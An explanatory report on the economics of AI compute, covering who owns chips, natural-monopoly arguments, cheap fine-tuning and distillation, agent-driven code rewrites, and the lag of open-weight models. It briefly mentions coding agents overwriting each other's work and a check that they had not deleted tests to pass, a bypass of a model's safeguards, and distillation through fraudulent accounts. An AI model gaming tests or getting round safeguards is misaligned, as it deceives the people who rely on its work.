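| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Its parent company, Meta |
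| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | Its own data centres |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million chips. Allowing for the weeks or months it takes to install new chips, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running by then, so the five used about 38%. If installation took longer and only 12 million were running, they used about half. Much of the rest was used for selecting posts and advertisements for social media feeds, for running open-weight models, or for work by smaller AI companies and by researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

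So the frontier developers had not bought up all the compute, and a newcomer with enough money could rent some. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier by renting compute. In 2026 Anthropic even agreed to rent from a direct rival, xAI. The deal covers the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Can everyone rent?

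The spare compute may not last. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and the amount they use quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Anyone else would have to compete for the rest, probably at higher prices.

According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, slower than either company's spending on compute. Supply is still increasing quickly, though. In the same figures, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

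A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large technology companies' capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected industry-wide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, it projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

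A developer doesn't need that much money of its own if others will lend it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how it raised the money. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to a separate company, which is buying more than a gigawatt of TPUs and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of it. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres, and Google will cover some of their losses if the company renting the buildings stops paying.

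Broadcom and Google took on these risks because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. No supplier has a similar reason to guarantee the debts of a group that needs 200 chips for three months. That group has to pay the short-term prices that pushed Anthropic into a loss.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute, which is more than 20 times its current annual compute bill. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it also intends to set up its own data centres. In November it filed to sell new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that only two companies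 outside banking had larger cash reserves at the end of June. He also thinks Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments.

### The gap between universities and companies

Universities trained many of the largest neural networks until about 2010. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2021, the average industrial model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry also rose, from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020.

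For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing equipment. Only about 10% had access to H100s. A group that owns eight H100s and runs them all year at 35% utilisation gets 9 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 218,000 times as many chips as that group.

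The comparison is slightly unfair, since OpenAI shares its 1.7 million H100s among thousands of experiments and around a billion users. Some useful training also fits on university equipment. Khandelwal's team showed that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original training used 64 chips for three days. But academics can't afford to check whether a new design keeps its advantage at the frontier.

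### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all the customers more cheaply than two or more firms could. High fixed costs can have this effect. Suppose a developer spends *F* on making a model and *c* each time somebody uses it. Serving *Q* uses then costs

*F* + *cQ*,

or *F*/*Q* + *c* per use, which falls as *Q* rises. Two developers that shared the same customers would spend 2*F* + *cQ*, because each would have to make its own model. The bigger *F* is compared with *cQ*, the more expensive the second developer is for society, and the harder it is for that developer to earn its money back.

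Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly for this reason. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they described competition between leading developers as fierce but still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that users' conversations with a popular model provide data for improving it, which attracts more users.

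Goldstein and Salib disagree. They say the fixed cost should be judged relative to the size of the market, and they give rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion a year to run it and $13 billion in revenue. With these numbers, serving the market would cost $6 billion with one developer and $7 billion with two. After running costs, $8 billion of revenue would remain, enough for eight developers to train a model each if competition didn't push prices down.

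The $1 billion fixed cost is a weak assumption because a frontier developer has to pay for all its experiments as well as the final training run. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was reportedly about $16 billion, and roughly half of its compute went to research and training. If the fixed cost is $8 billion instead of $1 billion, the same market has room for only one developer.

But the market has grown quickly. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, so a rival may now be able to afford a fixed cost that would have been too high in 2025. How many frontier developers can survive depends on whether their revenue keeps up with their research spending. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the latest quarter. At that pace, it would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, not much more than the 4-fold growth in its compute spending.

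Running a model is also expensive. Serving customers took about 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, whereas copying an ordinary program costs almost nothing. When the cost of serving each customer, *c*, is large, a giant company has less of an advantage over one with a tenth of its customers.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that cheaper followers limit what the leaders can charge. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, by the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an excess loss only about 1.4 times as high. New methods also reduce the compute needed to match an older model. The essay relies on Ho and colleagues' estimate that this amount halves every eight months. Whitfill's criticism has put that estimate in doubt, but the followers exist whether or not the rate is exactly right. Goldstein and Salib also think environments have become more important than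 data from users, and a company can build environments without having any customers.

Recent history mostly supports them. In 2017 Google had the transformer, the money and the data centres, but two start-ups later overtook it. Prices don't look like a monopolist's either. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, even as usage grew.

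Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where power may last longer. Both successful start-ups took money from the companies that rent them chips. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that such deals tie the most promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace. It cites a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator. Goldstein and Salib reply that no large investor owns either company outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

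*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the industry, which differ in how much capital a competitive model requires and how easily customers can switch models. If capital requirements and differences between models both remain large, a few giant companies dominate. If both shrink, models become more like generic medicines, and many companies can make them. Compute owners and chipmakers do well in all four futures. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they fit the current evidence, which shows more competition between models than between the companies that own the hardware.

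### If the boom ends

By November 2026, analysts were discussing what would happen if the AI boom ended in a crash. A long slump could leave some data centres without customers, and it isn't clear who would end up owning them.

After earlier booms, the public kept useful equipment that investors had overpaid for. American railway tracks from the 1880s were still in use in the 1920s, and internet companies grew by using fibre-optic cable laid by telephone companies that later went bankrupt. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, doubts that this will happen again, because AI chips become obsolete within one to three years. On this view, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless to a newcomer, and only hyperscalers with steady profits from other businesses could keep buying the latest chips. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust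 can make Big AI bigger*, also expects dominant firms to absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares a possible crash with the fibre bust and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. This seems most plausible for buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips and take years to arrange.

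Kshirsagar may underestimate how long chips last. Anthropic's lenders accepted five-year leases with the chips as security, although they wanted Broadcom to back most of the money. Older chips also remain useful to people who aren't trying to build the best model. If a crash cut the price of an H100 to 50 cents an hour, $1 million would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as at $2. That would help a university, but it is still about 600 times less than OpenAI could buy at $2 an hour with the $2.5 billion it may be spending on its final runs this year.

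## What can a developer with little money build?

A developer with little money can build a lot by starting from a model that someone else trained. For a few thousand dollars, they can make a small free model rival much larger ones at one kind of task. AI agents can rewrite a very large program for little more than $100,000. Training a good general-purpose model from scratch still costs millions, and the result falls well short of frontier models.

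### What four budgets bought

Four projects from late 2025 range in cost from $100 to more than $100 million. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat trains a small chatbot from scratch in about four hours. Weibo, a Chinese social-media company, trained VibeThinker-1.5B mainly for mathematics. INTELLECT-3, from the American start-up Prime Intellect, handles mathematics, science and programming. MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts, built M2 mainly for programming. SWE-bench Verified, in the last row, tests a model's ability to fix software.

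| Cost | Project | Starting point | Score | Frontier model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | nanochat | None | MMLU 31.5% | About 90% |
| $7,800 | VibeThinker-1.5B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math | AIME 74%, GPQA Diamond 47% | GPT-5: 95% and 86% |
| About $1.5 million | INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | AIME 88%, GPQA Diamond 74% | Gemini 3 Pro: 95% and 92% |
| $141 million | MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax's own research | SWE-bench Verified 69% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77% |

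The costs aren't strictly comparable. MiniMax's figure is all its spending on research compute in the year to September 2025, including compute for other models. Prime Intellect used 512 chips for two months, and its cost in the table is calculated at $2 per chip per hour.

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so nanochat's score reflects very little knowledge. Willison (2025) describes its conversation as "almost coherent". VibeThinker came much closer to the frontier in competition mathematics, but its 1.5 billion parameters can store few facts, and it did badly on the science questions, which require a lot of knowledge.

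INTELLECT-3 seems to have almost caught up, mostly through ability that came from Z.ai. Z.ai's finished version of the same model scored 82% on AIME and 73% on the science questions. Prime Intellect spent $1.5 million and added six points on AIME and one on the science questions. Z.ai had spent $216 million on research compute in the year before it released that model.

### Renting a model

The cheapest way to use a frontier model is to send it requests over the internet and pay for each one. Suppose a housing charity builds a program to answer tenants' questions. The program searches the charity's guides for the most relevant passages, then sends them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The charity also writes a few hundred test questions with known answers and reruns them whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

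Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A request of 5,000 tokens with an answer of 500 would cost three-quarters of a cent, so ten thousand questions a month would cost $75.

This fails when the search misses the right passage, or when the model lacks a skill that instructions can't give it. Anyone can rent the same model, so the charity has no technical advantage, and its advantage has to come from its guides and from knowing what tenants ask.

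### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer collects examples of the task with good answers, perhaps a few thousand, and continues training the model on them. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and some companies offer fine-tuning as a service for their closed models.

Memory used to be the obstacle. A training program typically stores about 16 bytes for each parameter it adjusts, which cover the parameter, the direction to adjust it in and some running averages. Training all of an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 gigabytes, more than an H100 holds.

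Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. One layer of a model might contain a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves these alone and uses

*W* + *BA*

in their place. *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a correction for every number in *W*, but training has to set only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

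The 8 is called the rank. It limits the correction, because every column of *BA* is a mixture of the same eight lists of numbers. Such a limited correction is often enough, since fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses skills it already has. The frozen parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and LoRA adds less than one gigabyte for the new numbers. With care, fine-tuning the model this way fits on a good gaming graphics card.

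LoRA cuts computation by only about a third, from six operations per parameter for each token to about four, because the program must still pass every example through the whole network and trace the errors back. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 15 minutes on an H100 at 35% of its peak speed, or about 50 cents. A small job would probably run less efficiently, but even at ten times the price it would cost only $5.

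The examples therefore usually cost far more than the computing, which suits groups that have material nobody else has. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the non-profit Mozilla, mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

LoRA works less well when the model has a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on large amounts of code and mathematics, though it damaged the model's other abilities less. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets if the developer applied it to every layer and raised the learning rate. Neither method is a good way to teach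 a model new facts. Gekhman et al. (2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly and became more likely to invent answers as they did so. The housing charity would do better to keep its facts in the guides and use fine-tuning only to change how the model answers.

### Distillation

A developer who lacks good examples can get a stronger model to write them. They collect questions, have the stronger model (the teacher) answer them and show its reasoning, throw out bad answers and fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the rest. If the developer also has the teacher's parameters, the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it outputs.

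Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this with only 1,000 examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). From a pool of 59,000 questions, they chose ones that were difficult, varied and well written, and used Google's Gemini to generate the reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, a free model from Alibaba, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 57%. OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, scored 74%.

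But Alibaba had trained that model on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost nearly $6 million at the same rental price. The $14 of further training mainly taught the model to reason for longer with abilities it already had.

A student model can also copy its teacher's style without gaining its ability. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters at first thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover, and they stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A developer who distils a model therefore has to test it on questions unlike those in the training set.

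### A small model from scratch

Training from scratch makes sense when the model can be small or the developer wants full control of the data. The developer gathers text, removes duplicates, scores each page for quality with a simpler model and discards the worst. The developer then trains several tiny models on different mixtures of the remaining text and uses the best mixture for the full training run.

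Small language models have become much cheaper to train. OpenAI's training of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, according to figures from Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat passed GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73. The record time for passing that score then fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in March, when the project switched to a text collection called ClimbMix, according to a copy of its leaderboard on GitLink. At $24 an hour for the eight chips, the better text cut the cost from $66 to $48.

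Nvidia made ClimbMix by sorting web pages into groups and training many small models to find the best mixture of the groups. So even this $48 model, which starts with random parameters, benefits from work that a rich company paid for.

The result still matches only a seven-year-old model. Experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could then hold about 250 megabytes of facts, however carefully its developer chose the text. Small models do better at narrow jobs. Mozilla describes one that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose a sick cassava plant from a photo, using a phone with no signal.

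Developers also have less guidance at this size. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026), a review of research on training with limited compute, finds that researchers have barely tested scaling laws on small hardware. Someone with one graphics card therefore can't assume that 20 tokens per parameter is still the best ratio.

### Large programs from small teams

Small teams can now also build ordinary software that used to need large ones. The clearest example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of those mistakes before the program can run.

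*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, moved the whole program from Zig to Rust in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The agents kept overwriting each other's work until Sumner banned the commands that caused it.

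None of the translated code worked at first. More agents fixed the errors that stopped it from running, then kept working until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year, working on nothing else, so in practice nobody would have tried. The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and it fixed 128 bugs from the old version. One of the 19 came from an instruction placed inside a safety check. Zig always ran the instruction, but Rust removes such checks from finished programs, along with any instructions inside them.

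Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used Claude Fable 5 before its release. An outsider would have had to pay the $165,000 and wait for the model's release.

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a second case, in which GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the token bill at about $120,000 and Stephen Toub's own time at three weeks, spread over three and a half months. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

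GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, with a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. No human read all of the new code. In GitHub's tests, the new version ran three to six times faster than the old one in the usual setup.

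Smaller jobs can be very cheap. In February 2026, a Cloudflare engineer used AI to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in about a week for $1,100 in tokens. The new version covered 94% of the original's functions, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*.

All of these projects copied something that already existed. The old program shows what the new one should do, and its tests catch most mistakes. Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder for agents because nobody can write a complete test for how an app should feel, or decide automatically whether a feature should exist. In a partial counterexample, three OpenAI engineers started from an empty project and directed Codex to produce about a million lines of code in five months. But OpenAI sells Codex, and the number of lines is a poor measure of a program's quality.

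These rewrites weaken Casado's claim that money can't speed up conventional software development much. With his budget, Sumner did in 11 days what would have taken three people a year. But the developer now needs access to a frontier model that someone else controls.

### When access disappears

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports.

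Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Customers had no say in the matter. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions that the model used for the Bun port was also unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Willison quotes Anthropic's promise to start restoring access the next day.

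Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could switch to a slightly worse one. But a company whose product depended on the newest model had nothing to sell for almost three weeks. Providers can also raise prices, retire old models or refuse to serve a country. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

An open-weight model protects a developer from much of this, since nobody can delete the copies people have downloaded. But large models are expensive to run. A trillion parameters stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, most of the memory in a server with eight H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that server costs $140,000 a year even if nobody uses it. Most small developers therefore rent open models from hosting companies. They are still better off, because they can switch hosts. When DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August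 2026, anyone with suitable chips could offer the same models for less.

Smaller open models run on cheaper hardware but score lower. Mozilla compared models using the Intelligence Index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip was 23 points below. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The developers most often complained about computing costs, security and maintenance. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its evidence about the drawbacks of open models is especially credible.

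### Licences

The licences for "open" models vary widely. Some developers use standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone change a model and sell the result. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the models that handle images. The first condition doesn't affect a small developer, but the second could stop a start-up in Paris from using those models.

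A free licence also doesn't give people what they need to recreate the model. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Developers can adapt such a model, but they can't rebuild it without the parts they dislike or check whether the test questions were in the training text. The equivalent in ordinary software would be a program that anyone may run and modify but whose source code stays secret.

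### Disputes over distillation

The makers of closed models generally forbid customers to use the output to train competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
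| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |

Anthropic writes that it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it.

At this scale, distillation is cheap compared with research. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens for $390,000, about 0.3% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. That much carefully targeted material could greatly improve a model's programming. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 0.3 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its models' general ability, though they could have helped with grading.

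Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic identified the companies from its own records. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and says distillation makes Chinese companies look more innovative than they are. It doesn't object to distillation itself, and notes that companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

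The countermeasures may affect small developers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers often used those programmes to get access. It is also working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation. If these measures succeed, small developers will have to rely more on open-weight teacher models, whose licences often allow distillation.

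### Why companies give models away

The supply of free models depends on companies that spend large sums on them. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta gives Llama away. Meta earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so releasing Llama cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg also didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed system, the way its apps depend on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to improve the tools Meta uses.

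Companies that sell something else have a similar motive. Nvidia sells chips, which people need to use the models and data it releases, such as ClimbMix. An open release also helps a developer behind the frontier attract users who would otherwise choose the leader. Chinese companies have another reason, since many foreign customers won't send private data to servers in China but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on it had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

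DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that openness helps attract talented people. That reason may last longer than the commercial ones, which could disappear if a company takes the lead or needs the money. In 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. After such a ban, developers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

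### Public and donated computers

Governments could reduce this dependence by paying for the training themselves. The best example so far is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The team trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips of the public supercomputer Alps. They published the parameters, the training code and the means to rebuild the data set. The training data excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and about 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

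Training took around 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. On a set of general language tests, the larger version averaged about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then 14 months old. That may be good enough for a public body that needs a model with a known and lawful history, but someone who wants an agent to rewrite Bun would need a much stronger model.

Public computers can also handle larger models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared European machines. Engineers had thought this impractical, partly because the connections between the chips were too slow.

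The United States has spread its public computing more thinly. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives hundreds of research projects access to government supercomputers and to chips, models and cloud credits donated by companies. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, about a twentieth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone. The pilot helps academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but its computing is shared among too many projects for any of them to do a large training run.

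One American group, Marin, found a donor. The project began at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. In August 2026, it started training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year. The team makes everything about the run public as it happens, including the data, the code and the failures.

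The run uses eleven Nvidia systems with 72 chips each for about three months and needs 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That would cost about $4.5 million at the rental prices used above. The team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the final run's compute. They noticed that the parameter updates were behaving oddly and added a penalty to stop the large run from breaking down. They also published a forecast of the final loss in advance. An earlier forecast, for a 129-billion-parameter model, was within 1% of the actual loss.

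Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the compute came from the charitable foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December. Ten people can evidently manage a run of this size, but few groups will receive a gift worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's likely budget for final runs in 2026 would buy about 600 times as much compute.

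### Training over the internet

Groups without a data centre can also pool chips in different places. But chips training one model normally have to exchange their adjustments after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of adjustments takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three hours.

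In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps. The sites then share the total change in their parameters, average it and start again from the same point. This cuts the traffic 500-fold. Later versions share only the largest few percent of the changes and store those with less precision.

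Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, was then the largest model trained this way. People could join or leave the run without permission, and a blockchain recorded and paid for their contributions. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla in 2022. It scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Each participant supplied a server with eight data-centre chips, not a home computer.

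*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) is much more optimistic about AI without big data centres. Training runs over the internet have been growing several times faster than frontier runs, but from a tiny base. OpenAI's estimated budget for final training runs in 2026 would buy more than 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Pooling helps groups that already have chips but lack a data centre. It doesn't make computing cheaper, because someone still has to pay for every chip and its electricity.

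For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the big AI companies. It found working alternatives at every step except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. The centre favours decentralisation, but the projects described here fit its finding. Small groups have managed the remaining steps, from collecting data to running a finished model, and a few have trained large models from scratch with public or donated chips.

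## Will the largest developers' lead shrink or grow?

The largest developers' lead will probably shrink on jobs that only need a good enough model, but may keep growing on jobs where a better model is always worth more. The best open-weight models have mostly stayed three to seven months behind the best closed ones. But large or well-funded companies make those open-weight models, and a small developer who trains a model from scratch is years behind.

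### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined set of benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

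A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it became available to download in November. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, comparing each day's best open-weight model with earlier record holders on its Capabilities Index. Because the scores are estimates, it refitted the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

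That test is generous, and it gave an average lag of four months. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and the record had been rising by about 14 points a year. The gap was therefore equal to nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter test's result.

Other estimates cover particular skills. Mozilla used METR's measurements to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 hacking exercises and on attacks against simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the exercises. On one network, where the full 32-step attack would take an expert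 about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, adds later estimates for cybersecurity and for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

| Basis of comparison | Lag | Source |
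|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmarks, best open model (December 2026) | 3 months | Raschka |
| Combined benchmarks, best American open model (December 2026) | 6 months | Raschka |
| Capabilities Index (January to May 2026) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks (September 2026) | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity (July 2026) | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity (October 2026) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
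| Furniture assembly (September 2026) | 7 months | Epoch AI |
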